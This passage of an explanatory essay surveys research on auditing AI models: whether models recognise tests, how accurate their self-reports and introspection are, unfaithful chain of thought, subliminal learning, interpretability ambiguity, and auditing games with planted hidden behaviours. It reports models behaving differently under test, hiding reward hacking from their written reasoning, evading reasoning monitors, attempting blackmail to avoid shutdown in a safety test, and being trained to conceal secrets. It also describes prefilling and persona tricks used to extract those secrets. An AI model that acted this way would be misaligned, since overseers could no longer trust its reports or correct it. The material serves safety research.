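with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If Z carries 0.005 nats about the setting, a model that gives some kind of reply in 2 per cent of tests can give it in at most 12 per cent of real conversations. At half a nat, the limit reaches 100 percentage points and rules nothing out.

This bound concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out a model that behaves differently when it sees a rare trigger. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in one real conversation in a million and never in a test. On average, the phrase carries almost no information about whether a conversation is real or a test, but the model could do anything when the phrase appears.

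To show that a model can behave in this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and another when they said it was in use. On new prompts it always printed the right label. When the instructions were reworded but kept their meaning, it printed the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of all cases it printed neither label. Santos-Grueiro argues that because about 1,500 training examples were enough, we cannot rely on ordinary training to prevent such switching. But those examples directly rewarded switching, so the result is weak evidence about training that doesn't. The model had also learned to respond to particular wording, which is much easier than recognising a test.

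### Whether models recognise tests

Leading models can recognise many tests without being told. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine of them transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with software tools.

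In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. They chose the best questions for each model separately, because a question that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Among open-weights models, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger ones were better at recognising tests.

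A model with a score of 0.89 could behave very differently in tests and in real use. For some cut-off, the share of tests that the model rates above it must exceed the share of real conversations rated above it by at least 1 − √(2 × 0.11), or about 53 percentage points. A model that misbehaved only when its rating fell below that cut-off would misbehave at least 53 percentage points more often in real use than in tests.

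Part of the score may reflect a transcript's style rather than its purpose. Li and colleagues found that every model they tried rated real conversations with one Claude model as the least test-like, and that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. They also measured only whether models recognise tests when asked. They expect models to notice fewer tests unprompted, but this assumes that models answer the question honestly, and no one had tested that assumption.

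Some models mention unprompted that they are being tested. In results that Li and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs in one study, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. But a model may register the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau compared the activations of six open models on pairs of phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The average difference gave a direction in each model's activations that, at the best layer, separated real prompts from test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. However, when a separate model checked the replies to 1,000 test prompts for signs of awareness, it found none in at least 93.9 per cent of them. Replies to the prompts with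 the most test-like activations were hardly more likely than the rest to show such signs.

A difference in activations doesn't show that a model acts on it, but several studies cited by Li and colleagues found that altering such directions changed how models behaved in safety tests. There is therefore good evidence that leading models can often recognise tests, and some evidence that this affects what they do. It is less clear how often recognising a test makes them behave better than they do in ordinary use.

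### What models say about themselves

A developer might ask a model how it would behave in a situation that is too expensive or dangerous to test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked whether such predictions are accurate. They measured nine kinds of behaviour, including demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools, in 12 model versions from six companies. In one test, they asked questions from many academic subjects, pushed back when the model was right, and recorded how often it gave up its correct answer in each subject. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would give in 0 per cent of the time in every subject.

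Each prediction method's score was its correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess. Two comparisons tested whether a model's answers were about itself: the model's answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and predictors that used no input from the model.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
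| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
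| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information made models' answers more accurate, but asking a model about itself did not. When models saw the exact questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. One difference was that models given only a description estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The largest models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

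These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing particular to know about any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in general knowledge was specific to a model, compared with about 97 per cent for some tests of rule-breaking with tools. But prediction is especially hard on those tests, since a model that sees only the start of a long task has to guess how the rest will go. The models' answers also contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not supply, so the study doesn't rule out a little self-knowledge. It also couldn't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

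Training a model on its own record improved some of its predictions but also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Like MacKay's tea drinker, the model was no longer in the condition the prediction described.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model has difficulty reporting how often it behaves in a certain way because that rate is a property of the whole set of weights, and no single run of the network contains it. If so, a model might answer more accurately when asked about its present state.

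### Reports of a model's present state

Researchers can test such reports by changing the internal state and checking whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations after a request of the form "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

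At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly identified it in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. A model pushed towards the word "dust" may write "dust" without detecting anything about its own state, so Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an intrusion before naming the word. The injections didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions.

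Failures were much more common than successes. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. He also warned that models may invent details about how an injected thought feels.

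In another experiment, Lindsey asked a less artificial question, whether the model had meant to say something. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference between the answers must have come from the model's earlier internal state.

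It is less clear what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody edited its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. They may detect that something is odd without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues also re-examined earlier studies in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so those results did not show any special access to internal states.

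*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that models' reports followed changes to their hidden states while the visible text stayed fixed. But replications described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggest that models often notice an anomaly and then make up what it was. This is a good reason not to call the ability self-monitoring in a strong sense. A report that something is unusual can still be useful to an outside observer, but it would not tell them much.

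Whether a model reports a state also depends on how the question is put. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not researchers had injected a concept. When they explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, it detected 39.9 per cent of injections, and false alarms hardly increased. Other states may go unreported under every kind of questioning that researchers try. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour and that the model could learn to name without error. The state produced no more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

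Training can make some of a model's reports about itself more reliable. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, used models that send each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. He trained them to answer questions such as which expert ranked highest for a given word in layer 17. With 256 experts in a layer, a random guess would be right once in 256 times, and anyone with access to the model's internals can check the answer. He found that models could learn to report this and several other internal facts. This doesn't show that they would also report their aims correctly, because trainers have no equally clear record of a model's aims to check its answers against.

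### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This text is more likely to reveal what caused an answer than a later self-description is, because the model reads each step as input for the next. If a calculation is too long for one run of the network, the model has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place.

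A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what decided that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples where the first option was always correct. The models then tended to pick the first option on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note saying that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was included, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring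 gave full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases.

A hint of this kind is easy to use, so it can influence a model without the model writing anything down. Later that year, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made the hints harder to use. When a model had to do several steps of work to use a hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed that work. Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence of a complicated plan than of a simple bias, at least when the model has no reason to hide the plan.

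That condition may become harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI said that these findings came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall. It still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

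Fortune (2026) reported another concern about Astra's looped design, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so more of its computation can happen between one written word and the next. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

### Information that a human reader cannot extract

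Outputs can also carry information about a model that no reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything except numbers and used the rest to train a student, a copy of the original model without the instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before the training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher that had not been told to love owls had no such effect.

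Harmful traits could pass from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher, trained to write insecure code, had begun to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave malicious answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with under 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

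The numbers did not contain an ordinary code. Other models failed to find the trait in the numbers when asked, and a model shown the numbers in a prompt, rather than trained on them, did not acquire it. The effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, which suggests that the signal depended on the starting weights they shared.

A short calculation shows why starting weights are important. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount d. For some prompt, let J be the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of J<sup>T</sup>Jd, where J<sup>T</sup> is J with its rows and columns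 exchanged. The part of this change that points along d has the same sign as

d<sup>T</sup>J<sup>T</sup>Jd = |Jd|<sup>2</sup>,

which is never negative. So the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, and it usually moves it closer, whatever the prompt is about. If the student started from different weights, its own table would be different and the argument would fail.

Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this result and tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the teacher three extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. They then trained a student to copy only those three outputs, using images of random noise and no digits. The student correctly identified more than half of the digits it was later shown, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A student with different starting weights learned nothing useful.

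The owl numbers therefore contained information about the teacher's weights, but only a learner with the right starting weights could use it. Someone who could train such a learner on the numbers could then detect the teacher's preference by asking the learner for its favourite animal. A person with only the numbers, and no access to the weights, would find nothing in them about owls.

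## What reading the internals settles

Someone with internal access can copy a model exactly, save it partway through a reply, change one activation and rerun the rest, whereas a player with one copy of Moore's machine D gets a single attempt. But even someone who knows the model's complete state and mechanism may have no idea why it gave one answer and not another.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

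*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed how large this gap can be by applying the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip, the MOS 6502. The chip was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had already removed its casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this map could start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, while recording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

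Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two games, because they do small jobs, such as forming part of an adding circuit, that not every game needed. A careless investigator might conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

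Some transistors switched at a rate that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as some neurons respond to brightness. But none of the five that Jonas and Kording presented had a direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical analysis of all the transistors together identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

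Engineering students learn a much more useful description. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It might then add the numbers in two small stores, called registers, and keep the result. The adding unit consists of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the analyses produced this description, even though their data were complete.

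The study is good evidence that those methods miss a great deal, but weaker evidence about what complete access can achieve. The simulation only started the games, and Jonas and Kording acknowledged that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one simple operation. Engineers do understand the 6502, but its designers had decided that it would have registers and adders before anyone drew the transistors. Nobody chose the parts of a trained neural network, so a researcher who thinks she has explained one has no design to check her explanation against.

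### How many explanations fit a small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a network's weights and activations to work out the algorithm it follows. They often write about "the circuit" behind a behaviour, as if there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that had learned XOR ("exclusive or"). XOR gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

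An explanation here consists of an algorithm made of logic gates and a place in the network for each of its steps. Some researchers look for the place first by searching for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that performs the task on its own. The circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit's output differs from the whole network's, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. They then interpret each unit in the circuit as a gate. Some cut-off in the unit's activation must separate the inputs for which the gate outputs 1 from those for which it outputs 0, and the gates must fit together from one layer to the next.

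Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate steps. Suppose the algorithm checks whether the inputs are "not both 1" and whether "at least one is 1", and outputs 1 if both are true. For the inputs 1 and 1, "not both 1" is false, so the output is 0. To test whether a unit carries the result of "not both 1", a researcher records its activation when the network runs on 1 and 0, then runs the network on 1 and 1 with the recorded activation substituted. If the unit does carry that result, the output should now be 1. Méloux and colleagues scored each step by the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm gave the same output. With four possible input pairs, each step has 16 possible swaps, and a perfect score is 1.

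Neither approach led to a single explanation.

| Search | What might have been unique | Test | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place first | The circuit | Circuit error of 0 | 85 perfect circuits |
| Place first | The algorithm in a given circuit | Gates fit all activations | 535.8 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Algorithm first | The algorithm | Swap score of 1 | Both of the algorithms tried |
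| Algorithm first | The place of a given algorithm | Swap score of 1 | 159 placements for the two algorithms |

The place-first search found 45,543 interpretations of a network with seven units after its inputs. Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks, with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the place-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with the algorithm. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. The place-first figures are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network.

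Researchers could not list every circuit in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. But the last few layers were small enough to search separately, and the search found 3,209 working circuits there. If the earlier layers contain at least one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### One unit with two interpretations

A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have multiple interpretations. In one of its circuits, the first unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. Describing this unit as a gate with two possible outputs requires a threshold between its three activity levels, and the threshold can go in either of two places.

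| Inputs | Activation of the first unit | Cut at −0.003: "not both 1" | Cut at 0.321: "neither is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | Yes | Yes |
| One is 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | Yes | No |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | No | No |

The second unit behaves the same way, with cuts at 0.230 and 0.693. XOR gives 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the algorithm needs one unit for each. The first unit could be "not both" and the second "neither", or the other way round. Each choice allows 12 interpretations of the later units, which makes 24 for this circuit alone.

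Since each unit distinguishes three cases, we could stop describing them as gates and say more simply that both count the 1s. That would remove this particular ambiguity, but allowing more kinds of description also allows more candidate explanations of everything else.

An intervention can help decide between the two interpretations. Suppose both inputs are 0, and a researcher lowers the first unit's activation to the level it has when one input is 1. If the unit means "not both", this lower level still represents yes, and the output should stay at 0. If it means "neither", the lower level represents no, and the output should become 1.

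The algorithm-first search of the same network relied on similar interventions. Of 56 formulas for XOR, 4 passed, in a total of 12 placements. In all 12, the second unit carried "both" or "not both" and the first unit never did, which favours reading the first unit as "neither". But the simplest formula also passed every test when a third unit, outside that circuit, took the first unit's role.

The explanations disagree less than the large counts suggest. Two of the four formulas turn into the other two if we rename some of the signals, for instance by calling "both" the opposite of "not both". A perfect circuit is a part of the network that would be sufficient by itself, so a network with spare parts can have several. These circuits conflict only if a researcher claims that one of them is the only circuit. Even allowing for this, the usual tests left more than one candidate, although every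 number in the network was known.

It is unclear how this carries over to language models. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up on small networks, reports that wider hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits, and that simpler tasks left a network with one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues similarly found fewer explanations when one network had to learn up to four gates at once. A language model is far larger than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but it also has far more to do, which should reduce it.

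### Matching claims to evidence

If several explanations can pass the same test, researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from a pass. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about a model's internals into claims that two things go together, claims that changing one changes the other, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case.

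A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations in one layer whether a model will refuse a harmful request. If the probe is accurate, the layer contains information about refusal. But the model may not use that information, just as the transistors that tracked brightness did not control it. If the researcher alters the activations and the model refuses more often, then those activations affect refusal on the prompts she tried. She still doesn't know whether anything else in the model can cause a refusal, or whether the same alteration would make the model refuse when someone tries a new way of tricking it.

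Suppose the model has complied with one harmful prompt, and she asks whether a certain change would have made it refuse. She can answer this for that change and that prompt by restoring the exact state, making the change and running the prompt again. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about digital models when they call claims of this kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A claim about what the model would have done had it not recognised the request as harmful is still hard to verify, because she must first decide which activations amount to recognising it.

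Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. Papers often used words such as "encodes" or "the circuit" to describe the effect of an intervention. The study was a pilot that ranked claims by their verbs, some of which may just be habits of the field, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false results.

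Some ambiguities come from the data. If every cheerful text a researcher uses is about films and every gloomy one is about hotels, no analysis of the resulting activations can separate mood from topic. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" at a time, have a similar problem because different sets of features can reproduce the activations about equally well. According to work that Joshi and colleagues cite, automatically written descriptions of features can score highly even when the features come from random structure.

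They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Internal access gives a researcher many more tools than a person at a keyboard has, but each tool detects only certain differences.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One could reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it works. Méloux and colleagues raise this point themselves, noting that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. In 2025 Neel Nanda and others proposed judging interpretability methods by their results on measurable tasks that stand in for researchers' real goals.

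This is convincing when the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything anyone will want to do. Both interpretations of the XOR unit predict the right output for all four inputs, so someone who only wants to predict outputs can use either. But they predict different results from lowering the unit's activation, so anyone who wants to repair or alter the network has to choose between them first.

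People also want explanations mainly for inputs that nobody has studied, and here the record is mixed. Joshi and colleagues list several methods from earlier research that looked successful on the original inputs but failed on new ones. Edits that changed a fact stored in a model stopped working when someone reworded the question. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, became poorly calibrated on unfamiliar text. Probes, including those built on sparse autoencoders, failed on new kinds of data.

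A pragmatist can answer that such methods didn't work, and that more varied tests would have exposed them. That is fair, but she then needs a reason to think her tests cover the inputs that matter. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal. A researcher can meet this condition without finding the one true explanation, as long as she excludes the rivals that would mislead her. She can often do so by changing the activations on which the explanations differ.

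### Finding the words a model is ready to use

The practical standard has had some success with large models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method for reading what Anthropic's Claude models are ready to put into words, whether or not they do. The "global workspace" in the title refers to a theory in neuroscience that people are conscious of whatever information the brain makes available to many of its processes at once.

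Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, for the current word and later ones. If h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, the lens for that layer is the average

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>],

taken over 1,000 prompts and over all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying a set of activations by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that those activations would tend to make the model produce, sooner or later, in a typical context. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that occur in only one of them.

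Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. "Spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the activations, so Gurnee and colleagues could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" without changing anything else. The model then answered 6.

They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that needed one unspoken step. The answer that fitted the substituted word became the model's first choice in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to have used the step before it had the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the swaps worked because the "spider"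 direction already contained a little of the answer "8".

The researchers also built a representation of the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens could express and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when they held the lens part fixed.

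Much of what a model does bypasses these directions. After Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A swap could also change how many characters the model reported in a line, but not where it ended its own lines. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each position, the model did much worse on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

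In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and fragments. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Removing so many directions may have changed more than the model's recognition of the test, but the result is still better evidence that this recognition affects behaviour than a difference in activations alone would be.

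The lens has limits, most of which its inventors describe. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction in text that a model reads) shows up as two words. Its lists of words also don't show how concepts relate to one another, and some lists make no sense to people. The lens finds little in the first third of the layers, perhaps because there is little to find or because it can't read them. Swaps of small numbers often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handled these numbers elsewhere or represented them in a form the lens missed. They don't think anyone should rely on the lens alone to monitor a model, since well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it.

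Their method also allows many combinations of words to describe the same activations, because there are more lens directions than there are numbers in a layer's activations at one position. The researchers chose combinations of few words, usually 25 or fewer. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory suggest that even 25 is too high a count of the separate ideas a model holds, because several of the words may describe the same thing. Anthropic invited the commentaries, which also include Nanda's replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights.

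### Boxes inside boxes

Ashby, whose textbook set out the theory of the black box, thought that opening one only reveals smaller ones. He pointed out that the final link between a bicycle's pedals and its wheel is the force that holds the metal's atoms together. Nobody sees that force, although people assume a bicycle is not a black box because they can see its mechanism. The 6502 processor has similar layers, from the adding unit down to the transistors and the silicon beneath them.

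A researcher who wants to predict what a neural network will do can stop this regress at arithmetic. The rules for adding and multiplying are public, and together with the weights and the input they determine the network's scores for the next token. She doesn't need to know what material carries out the arithmetic, just as she wouldn't need to know whether a button box contains a switch or a ball. She has to include rounding among the rules, because real computers round their results and may get slightly different totals if they add the same numbers in a different order. She also has to trust that the chip has no fault, which she can check by running the program on another machine.

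A similar regress begins when she asks what the numbers mean. The direction that the lens labels "spider" might stand for spiders, for animals that spin webs, or for animals with eight legs. She can test this with a question about scorpions, which have eight legs but spin no webs. If the result suggests that the direction stands for web-spinning, she can ask what counts as web-spinning for this model, but she will need more activations and replies to find out. Quine would have said that even a complete record of activations and replies might leave more than one acceptable translation.

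For some explanations, this second regress also stops. Once an engineer has decided which voltage counts as 1, a circuit is a one-bit adder if it gives the correct sum and carry for every pair of bits, which a four-row table is enough to check. Nobody can write such a table for "fraud". When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, "fraud" was among the words that appeared in the lens, and a researcher might reasonably use it as a warning sign in similar cases. She would have to test separately whether it also appears for kinds of fraud unlike any in her examples.

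## Experiments comparing outside and inside access

A researcher deciding whether to trust a warning sign such as "fraud" needs cases where she already knows the answer. She can create some by deliberately training a fault into a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. If some of them get only the outputs and others get the internals too, the results may also show which kind of access helps.

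In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early contest of this kind, called an auditing game. They trained a language model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, known as reward hacking, and to hide that it did so. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. The team without internal access failed, but it also lacked the training data, which may by itself reveal signs of a planted objective. The result therefore doesn't show whether that team needed internal access or the training data. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison.

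Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that human teams can't replay a game once they know its secret. They also mention a game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which output-only access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. More recent studies have mostly used language models as investigators, which allows thousands of repetitions.

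### Secrets that slip out when the prompt is unusual

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another answered as though every user was a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. The third followed instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, but was trained never to reveal what they said. The researchers told a smaller model, the auditor, what kind of secret to look for, and it tried to guess the secret.

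The best outside methods changed who wrote which part of the conversation. In prefilling, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model finished it. In user persona sampling, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. The model had been trained to keep its secret when it answered as an assistant, but it might not do so when it wrote as somebody else.

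For the internal methods, the researchers gave the auditor words or descriptions taken from the activations in a middle layer. One method, the logit lens, treats those activations as if they came from the last layer and lists the words they would produce. Others compare the activations with the numbers that represent each token, or use sparse autoencoders. The table gives results for questions that asked for the secret directly.

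| What the auditor received | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the reply | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| The same, plus the best internal method | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| The same, plus a prefilled reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| The same, plus a message written as the user | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The first and last columns show the percentage of correct guesses, so 50 is no better than chance for gender. The middle column is a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses. Almost no method worked on the secret word, partly because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language worked better.

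The internal methods were more useful when the model was responding to ordinary requests, such as a request for a hint. The best one raised the auditor's score from 42 to 85 for the secret word and from 52 to 85 for gender. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. The secret is still in the weights, but the activations during that refusal may not contain it.

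Prefilling and user persona sampling count as outside methods because they need only text input and output. But an ordinary chat window allows neither, so this study compares internal access with more outside access than most users have.

How the researchers planted the secret also affected the comparison. In an earlier version of the experiment, they trained two of the models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

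### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* has 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, two on example conversations and two on documents that described the behaviour. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained one of each pair to give evasive replies, and gave the other stronger training that also penalised confessions. After that, the models' statements about themselves were much less useful to an investigator.

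The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned a model for a fixed time, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run succeeded if a separate model judged that at least one guess described that behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools all worked from outputs. They were prefilling, user persona sampling, and text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any conversation. For each, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. With the helper, the investigator succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs using text completion, and in 53.2 and 51.6 per cent using the other two. Without the helper, none of the three did better than chat.

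The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models with the weaker secrecy training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent if the model had been trained on documents, but made little difference if it had been trained on conversations. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

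One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. In the document-trained version with weaker secrecy training, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With sparse autoencoders, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 runs. With activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, it found the behaviour in 14 runs. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs using prefilling with a helper, without reading any activations.

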